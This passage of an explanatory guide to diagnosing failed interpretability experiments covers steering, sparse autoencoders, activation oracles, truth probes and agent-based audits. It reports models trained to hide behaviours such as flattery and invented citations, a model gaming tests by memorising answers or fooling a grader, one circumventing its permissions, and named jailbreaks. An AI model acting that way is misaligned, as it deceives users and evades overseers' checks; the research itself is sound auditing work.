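| Generation code | The code needed for ablation sent Llama-3.1-8B into repetition loops in 13% of replies, compared with under 1% for the standard code | Used the same code with and without ablation |
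| Threshold formula | Shuffled scores for single heads varied so widely that the mean plus two standard deviations was 0.924 for the head that scored 0.840 | Also reported results without this threshold |

### How strong is the evidence for a threshold?

The paper doesn't give confidence intervals for its AUROCs. By a rough calculation, each has a standard error of 0.03 or slightly more. The jump from 0.617 to 0.778 in Qwen is therefore probably real, but the rise from 0.655 to 0.710 in Llama could be due to chance, and neither 0.710 nor 0.720 is clearly above the pass mark. The Llama results are also not independent of each other, because Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8-billion-parameter model and then training them on the outputs of larger models.

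Differences in statistical power could bias the comparison between model sizes in either direction. Qwen2.5-14B seldom changed its answer and so provided few examples, which may explain why it scored below the 7-billion-parameter model. If small models need more labels for this task, as they did for Wu and Wei's, the study underestimated them. Qwen2.5-0.5B had only 17 usable questions, and the paper rightly calls that result underpowered.

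A language model graded the replies, and one of the researchers relabelled 200 of them as a check. They agreed on 81%, and where both judged an answer either right or wrong, they disagreed 13% of the time. If 13% of the labels were wrong at random, Qwen2.5-1.5B's 0.632 would be about 0.68 with correct labels, close to the pass mark. All 200 replies came from models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters. If the grader is more accurate on larger models' replies, part of the apparent effect of scale comes from more accurate labels.

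The most serious concern is a confound described in the paper. Each model faced each kind of objection once per question, so every comparison between a reversal and a kept answer also compares two kinds of objection. A direction that encoded only the kind of objection could therefore predict reversals to some extent. It would probably do so better at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, because among questions where exactly one of simple doubt and emotional appeal caused a reversal, simple doubt caused it in 35 of 63 cases in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 64 in Qwen2.5-7B.

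Shuffling the labels within each question breaks this link, so the shuffled-label threshold doesn't account for it. As a partial check, the researchers computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. These were all broadly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests the main direction isn't only detecting the kind of objection. A better test would give a classifier only the kind of objection and use its score as the baseline at each model size.

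The study gives fairly good evidence that capitulation is easier to read in Qwen2.5-7B than in smaller Qwen models, and weaker evidence for a general threshold between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Other properties become readable at other sizes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports probes that scored near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters and about equally well at every size from 1 billion up. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), deception probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. Training matters as well as size, since probes exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models trained for reasoning.

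### When a larger model seems to defeat a method

A larger model may not be easier to interpret, even though having more units could reduce the need to use each one for several features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models with 7 to 89 million parameters. People saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units, no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was the smallest and nearly a decade old. People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, so a more interpretable model could have scored higher. However, the models also differed in architecture and training, which could hide a modest benefit of size, and the result concerns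 single units, not directions.

Some steering results get worse as models get larger. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering changed refusals less in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, and less again at 70 billion. They fitted an exponential curve to these results, but it has three adjustable constants, so it could fit almost any three points. They also didn't test whether stronger steering would restore the effect.

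A larger model may look harder to steer because the steering strength is too low for it. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models at a range of strengths. The effect grew up to a strength of about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and about 6 in the 70-billion one, and peaked at about the same level in both. At a strength of 1, the larger model would have looked harder to steer. The study used newer models and other behaviours, so it doesn't directly retest the earlier result, but it shows that model sizes should be compared at their best strengths. Billa found the opposite trend in five Pythia models, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

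The metric can also make a working method look like it failed. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness seemed to stop working in models above 7 billion parameters. Larger models more often replied that they had no comment, which lowered their score for informativeness. Adding a few example answers to the prompt restored the benefit in models of up to 65 billion parameters.

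Sometimes an experiment fails because of the model's family rather than its size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One method, DoLa, raised a truthfulness score from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama but left it at 0.29 in Llama 2 of the same size. A researcher who moved from the original Llama to a larger Llama 2 might have blamed the failure on size. Another method, task vectors, worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters but was less reliable in smaller ones.

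Large models may also counteract steering in a way that small ones rarely do. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering five models towards irrelevant topics. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of replies, while the other four did so in under 1%. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each topic, so weak steering alone doesn't explain the result. They can't say whether size, architecture or training caused the difference, and 3.8% is too low to explain a complete failure. If steering works at the start of a large model's replies but not overall, scoring the beginning and end of each reply separately would show whether the model is recovering partway through.

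## Test the objective

A method can score well on its objective without doing what it was designed to do, even when the data is sound, the layer is right and the model is large enough. In that case, more training may not help.

### What a sparse autoencoder's loss rewards

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into latents $z$, and the decoder, which stores one direction for each latent, turns them back into a reconstruction $\hat x$. The loss, averaged over the training data, is $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. Neither term depends on how the model later uses the activation. The loss is sometimes lower when the latents don't match the model's own concepts, although researchers hope that matching them will minimize it.

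Suppose a model has two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for films and one for praise, and praise occurs only in texts about films in the training data. If the autoencoder has a latent for each concept, a favourable film review activates both latents with value 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If it has one latent for films without praise and another for films with praise, the same review activates only one latent, with value $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, even though it has no latent for praise.

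Rare concepts also get too little weight in the loss. Leaving out a concept that appears in a fraction $p$ of activations with strength $c$ adds roughly $pc^2$ to the error. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens barely affects the loss, even if it is the one the researcher cares about.

### Use data with known answers

A researcher can use synthetic data to compare the training score with the number of true features the autoencoder found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs and gave each the correct number of directions and the correct average number of active latents. Their training score was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

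When all the directions were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. TopK allows exactly 20 latents for each activation, while BatchTopK allows an average of 20 across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

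In a more realistic version of the test, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. These figures are weaker evidence against the objective because half the directions were active in fewer than one sample in 2,200, and the test did not show that any method could find the rarest ones.

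Low feature recovery alone doesn't show that the objective is wrong, because training may have stopped at a poor solution. Comparing several versions of the method helps distinguish these problems. If versions with better training scores recover fewer features, the objective is misleading. If they recover more, better training may be enough.

Two studies that used the same synthetic benchmark disagree on whether better reconstruction means better feature recovery. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built the benchmark from 16,384 features, many of which tend to occur together or form hierarchies. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, these autoencoders explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

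Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. They differ from BatchTopK mainly in their loss, which adds up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. In the film example, a dictionary with only one latent does best if that latent responds to all texts about films, including favourable ones. The most direct way to test an objective is to change the loss while keeping the rest of the method fixed. In this case, the change improved recovery.

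But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, Matryoshka had the worst reconstruction and recovery, and TopK had the best. The two teams measured recovery slightly differently, but their training settings probably explain more of the disagreement, so a researcher should try several settings before concluding that the loss caused the failure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained ordinary probes on the benchmark with the correct labels. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with at most about 0.88 for the autoencoders' latents. The features were linear by construction, so a nonlinear representation can't explain the gap. Dense probes often beat sparse-autoencoder probes on real models too.

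### Replace part of the method with random numbers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which random numbers replaced part of what training normally learns. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the decoder and the thresholds for activating latents.

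The results below are for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For probing, the researchers classified texts using one latent or five, and guessing would score 0.50. For causal editing, they changed latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its output about the language spoken there.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
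|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and a second model use the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% for the version with directions close to random. They conclude that the partly random versions match trained autoencoders, and that the usual measures can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

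The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single random version matches the trained one on every measure. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The random directions' score of 0.55 is close to that. In the other two layers tested, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53, too close to 0.5 to show much difference from random directions.

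The version that did best in editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting direction. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers this limit to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the directions' freedom to move doesn't fully explain the result. The encoder was also free to learn which texts should activate each latent, which is what the interpretability test measures. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

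In the paper's significance tests, the trained autoencoders were ahead in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though each version had only three runs. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Later studies that used completely random dictionaries found clearer differences. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that trained latents did significantly better than random ones in 16 of 17 comparisons. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trials, more of the trained latents than of the random ones had names that passed a test, but a probe on the trained latents was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a trial would be completed (95% interval −1.2 to 4.9).

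A method can beat a random baseline and still do worse than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared ways of controlling a model of astronomical images. All 15 of its sparse dictionaries beat a random direction, but 13 did worse than a simple difference between averages.

A researcher also has to check the measures that stand in for a method's purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures and found that two could get worse as an autoencoder trained longer. On one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is slightly more than the gap between the trained autoencoder and the best random version in the table.

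Randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder shows that interpretability scores are also a weak measure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders often got similar scores whether they were trained on random networks or real ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found high scores on a random network, but the features didn't reappear when the autoencoder was trained with another seed, so agreement between seeds may be a useful additional measure.

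### Activation oracles and text inversion

Activation oracles have a similar problem, which comes from the questions in their training data. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples ask the oracle to identify words before or after a given position in a text. An oracle can therefore learn to recover the nearby text and answer questions by paraphrasing it, which the paper calls text inversion. Text inversion can produce correct answers, but a researcher could have got them by reading the text.

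Researchers tested the oracle by keeping the nearby text the same and changing what came earlier. In one test, a model worked on puzzles with or without a key piece of information. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the model's activations for each phrase in both contexts. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases.

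An oracle that recovered only the text would behave this way. A good oracle would too if the activations for those phrases didn't contain the missing information. Training a probe on the same activations to distinguish the two contexts would help decide between these explanations.

In another test, the oracle correctly identified why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. The researchers then introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, without changing the tokens whose activations the oracle received. The oracle gave the correct new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

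An oracle is a language model, so it can answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. When asked about politically censored topics in Chinese models, an oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. Running the oracle without activations is a simple control for this.

One of the negative results may have come from the metric. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.55–0.60 for detecting sycophancy, meaning answers that a model had changed to please the user, so the oracle seemed barely able to detect it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's answers were 50% accurate, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. If Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUROC from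 the oracle's final answers, they would have missed the signal in those probabilities.

### Repair the training and measure the gain

If the training data cause text inversion, better data should reduce it. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

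They then changed one component of the original training recipe at a time, keeping the amount of training fixed. Their benchmark combines 11 tasks, and a score of 0 corresponds to chance. Several of the tasks are designed so that recovering nearby text doesn't help.

| Training recipe | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| New questions only | 0.310 |
| Text written by the target model, instead of web text | 0.274 |
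| All changes, including more layers and stronger activations | 0.435 |

The new questions produced the largest gain of any single step, which supports the diagnosis. The researchers also report a substantial improvement on a task that presents the same tokens in different contexts, which is the most direct test for text inversion. But the questions accounted for only 0.066 of the total gain of 0.191, and the researchers call the improvements in capability marginal.

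The experiment also left most of the suspected cause in place, because the second change replaced the source of the text but the oracle still had to predict nearby words. A stronger test would remove that task, or vary its share of the training data, and measure how often the oracle's answers change when only the earlier context changes.

Some of the original failure came from giving the oracle too few activations. When the task was to explain why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. So localization and the metric contributed to the failure, as well as the objective. Separately, oracles may fail to verbalize a concept they still represent.

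### Truth probes without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, tries to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labels. The researcher adds "Yes" to a question to make one statement, $x^+$, and "No" to make another, $x^-$. A probe then assigns each statement a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

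$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+), p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't output 0.5 for everything.

Many properties besides truth satisfy both conditions. Let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions a bank and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss but does not measure truth. In practice, a linear probe can find only properties that the activations represent in a suitable linear form, which excludes some of them.

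In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested CCS on real models by adding features to the prompts, such as irrelevant words or a character's opinion. CCS often found these features instead of the correct answer.

In the original paper, Burns and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations. It uses neither term of the CCS loss but also reached high accuracy, though CCS did best. The success of both methods therefore depended heavily on the datasets, in which truth was one of the most prominent differences within each pair.

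In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other features are more prominent than the target feature. When a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

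The CCS loss can't be the only cause, because simple prompting and probes trained on labelled examples from easier tasks had the same problem. But changing the objective helped on another task, detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A linear probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

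Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would mainly use these methods where they have no correct labels. Without those labels, a probe that detects political leaning could look like one that detects truth.

### Tell a wrong objective from an unsound method

Where the right answer is known, the researcher can calculate its loss and compare it with the loss of the solution that training found.

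| Loss of the right answer | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Higher than the trained solution's | The objective favours a wrong answer |
| About the same | The objective doesn't determine the answer |
| Lower | Training stopped at a poor solution |

The film example belongs in the first row and CCS in the second. The equally common directions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment may belong in the third. The true directions and true latents would reconstruct those activations perfectly, while BatchTopK explained only about two thirds of the variance. But BatchTopK's encoder may be too simple to compute the true latents. The researcher can check this by fixing the decoder at the true directions, training only the encoder, and comparing the losses.

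Training the same kind of tool directly on the right answers also helps test the objective. If the tool then succeeds on new examples, it can do the task, and its usual objective is the more likely cause of the failure. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Oracles can therefore read at least some of what the activations contain, and their general training is more likely to be at fault than their design.

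If the tool fails even with direct training, but another method succeeds on the same activations, a new objective probably won't help. The tool may be unable to express the answer, as when a linear probe has to read nonlinear information. It is then unsuitable for this property, though it may work for others. The case for calling the tool unsound is much stronger if its output hardly changes when you replace the model's weights with random ones, as happened with Guided BackProp, and if this happens on several suitable tasks.

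## Test whether the reader could use the tool's output

An experiment can fail even when the tool's output contains correct evidence, because the person or AI agent reading the output may ignore the evidence, fail to pick it out or draw the wrong conclusion from it. In that case, improving the tool's training won't help much.

### Follow the information stage by stage

The researcher starts with a case where the right answer is known, then checks each stage between the model and the reader's conclusion for information about that answer. The fault probably lies just after the last stage that contains this information.

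| Stage | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model's activations contain the information | Train a probe on them |
| The tool represents it internally | Train a probe on the tool's own activations |
| The output expresses it | Show the output to a judge who knows the answer |
| The reader sees the output | Check the log of the reader's actions |
| The reader considers the right hypothesis | Search the reader's notes |
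| The reader chooses it | Score the final answer |

Radiology researchers have used a similar method for decades. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for lung nodules on X-rays. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a wrong decision. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

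Similarly, an agent's log shows that the agent received an output, but not that the output influenced the answer. To test for influence, the researcher can replace the output with one from a different model and see whether the answer changes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, reports that agents may act even when researchers withhold the decisive evidence for the action.

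A vague output can seem to support anything, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong. As a control, the judge who knows the answer should therefore also rate outputs from models that lack the behaviour, without knowing which model produced each output.

With enough runs, the researcher can calculate how often information is lost at each stage. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, define such rates for agents learning to use software tools. In general form, if $S_k$ is 1 when the information is present at stage $k$ and 0 otherwise, the loss at that stage is

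$$G_k = 1 - P(S_k = 1 \mid S_{k-1} = 1)$$

As an invented example, suppose the output contains the evidence in 80 of 100 runs. The agent reads it in 40 of those, considers the right hypothesis in 30 and chooses it in 27. The losses after the output stage are 50%, 25% and 10%, so the researcher should first fix the agent's frequent failure to read the output. Mao and colleagues point out that agents can also reach the right answer without the evidence, so the researcher should measure how often the agent succeeds without the tool.

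### When the agent doesn't use the evidence

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools both on their own and when used by an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, and training it not to admit the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged any guess correct. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with only chat and 12 that each added a different tool, and ran each configuration 16 times per model.

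Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate. In one test, Haiku received a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a stronger model that knew the behaviour judged whether at least 10% of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

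Haiku was the reader in both the single-prompt test and the investigations, so a weak reader can't explain the whole gap. But for sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, the single-prompt test used the model's response to one question, "What is your goal?", while the agent in the investigations received outputs from 50 prompts. The agent therefore had much more material to sort through, which may account for part of the gap.

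Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations for the gap, with different amounts of evidence. One is that agents under-use good tools. The text completion tool has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which can reveal what it learned in training. The agent never used this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and its success rate was about the same as the 35.5% it reached with chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote up to 100 inputs at a time and returned all the results.

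This is good evidence that the agent had been using the tool badly, but the change increased both the number and the variety of inputs. A researcher could separate these effects by requiring the agent to call the original tool a fixed number of times with inputs it chooses itself.

Noisy outputs may also distract the agent. In one configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. When it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from Petri. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

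Steering the models towards honesty lowered it further, to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. That failure belongs to an earlier stage, because the output itself was false. A more careful agent might have checked the confessions, but it would still have been better off without the tool.

The evidence that agents draw the wrong conclusions consists mainly of examples. One model wrote programs that passed tests by memorising the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Giving the agent the list of 14 behaviours would be one way to test this explanation. If it then chose the right one from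 the same outputs, that would suggest it had struggled to think of the hypothesis.

The agent could sometimes use interpretability outputs. In one set of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But the benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On average, the five tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

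### When the output leaves out the cause

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the function `randomNum(max, min)`, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the pipeline renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

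These experiments provided questions with measured answers. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. The table shows the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

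| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The three predictors came from different companies, so the result isn't specific to one model. Gemini did much worse with the NLA while the other two barely changed, so an unhelpful tool can lower some readers' scores more than others'.

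Karvonen and colleagues then tested other explanations. Having the tools changed 8–16% of Opus's yes-or-no answers, so Opus hadn't ignored them. Some answers might change on any rerun, but over 80% of the changes with the NLA were towards predicting no effect, which is hard to attribute to chance. These changes lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. A uniform shift towards "no effect" would leave AUROC unchanged, so such a shift can't explain why the tools failed to improve AUROC.

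The settings didn't seem to cause the failure either. The researchers varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of token positions per call from 16 to 64. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it couldn't miss anything by choosing the wrong positions. That didn't help, and neither did rewriting the prompts by hand or having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

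The researchers found a more likely explanation in the outputs, which usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely stated that one caused the other. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). When the researchers checked the descriptions of every token, the figure was only 1.2%.

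Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. By themselves, they predicted an edit's effect with an AUROC of 0.60. But adding them to the predictions from the conversation alone improved AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the conversation. Text inversion would produce the same kind of redundancy.

The reader therefore doesn't seem to receive the information, at least for the NLA. The link may be missing from the activations, or the tools may fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training existing tools on their data, which could help decide between these explanations. As a positive control for the reader, the researchers could also insert a true sentence about the cause into the outputs. If the score rose, that would show that the reader can use such evidence when it is present.

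Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues describe how this use differs from their test. In system cards, Anthropic usually examines cases where nobody can check the answer by editing the prompt. The behaviour also tends to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and may be represented more clearly in the activations. Anthropic also often makes claims about what the model believed, such as that it thought a way around its permissions was legitimate, rather than about what would have changed its behaviour.

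These differences mean the tools may work better in practice than in this test, but the differences aren't evidence that they do. The researchers acknowledge that claims about a model's beliefs often have causal implications. For example, saying that a model thought its action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained if it had thought the action was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive.

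They also point out that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with a reader who saw only the conversation. To show why this matters, they took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour and gave two older models only a description of each behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. A tool adds little if it suggests an idea the reader would have had anyway. The guessing may have been easier, though, because the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

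### When an oracle doesn't report what it reads

An activation oracle can also take in a concept without mentioning it in its answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows this with versions of Qwen3-8B trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". The researchers trained oracles on activations from different versions of the model and asked them for the secret word.

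| The oracle learned from | Secret words named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the suspect model was the worst at reading it. These figures are for the models that gave clues most readily. For models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. On a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a lower probability than the oracle trained on a "moon" model did, and the reverse was true for "moon".

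The model's activations must have contained the secret word, because the oracle trained on the original model could read it. When the model gave clues, probes on a late layer of the failing oracles identified which of the five words it was hiding with about 93% accuracy, almost the same as for the successful oracle.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Activations from the same models appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise each model instead of its word. The researchers also averaged the activations over the oracle's answer. If the oracle consistently answered "tree" when the word was "leaf", the probe might have identified "leaf" from that wrong answer. A better test would use activations from before the oracle starts its answer and evaluate the probe on models left out of its training data.

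An oracle is a copy of the language model with a removable set of extra weights in each layer. To find the layers responsible, the researchers removed these weights from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word. Removing them from layers 18 to 23, in the middle of the 36-layer network, raised the probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0. For "wave", it rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Removing them from layers 12 to 17 also helped, while removing them from the last six layers made little consistent difference.

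The suppression was most visible in the later layers, where the secret word fell far down the ranking of possible answers, but changes in the middle layers caused at least part of it. This supports the paper's conclusion that the fault lies in how the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. But the researchers tested each oracle only on its own word in this experiment. Testing other words too would show whether removing the middle-layer weights repairs the blind spot or makes the oracle more likely to name secret words in general.

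The failing oracles often gave the wrong word with high confidence, so a researcher can't rely on low confidence to flag wrong answers. It is safer to use an oracle trained on a version of the model that predates the suspected behaviour. If no such version exists, the researcher can check the oracle's answers against a probe, or against an oracle trained on a different fine-tuned version of the same model.

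## A full diagnosis: sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 it published a negative result about them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. Probes that used a few autoencoder latents did worse than dense probes on new kinds of data, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. The case suits a full diagnosis because the researchers tested several possible causes and listed the explanations they couldn't rule out.

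### The experiment

The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to learn fewer accidental patterns than a dense probe, and so to do better on new data.

Every probe read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply, to some harmful requests and kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked. They also placed some requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the request, which made the prompt as a whole harmless. A probe that detected only alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

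To test transfer, they changed the sources, the jailbreaks and the innocent tasks:

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an optimised string of characters | Two others, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
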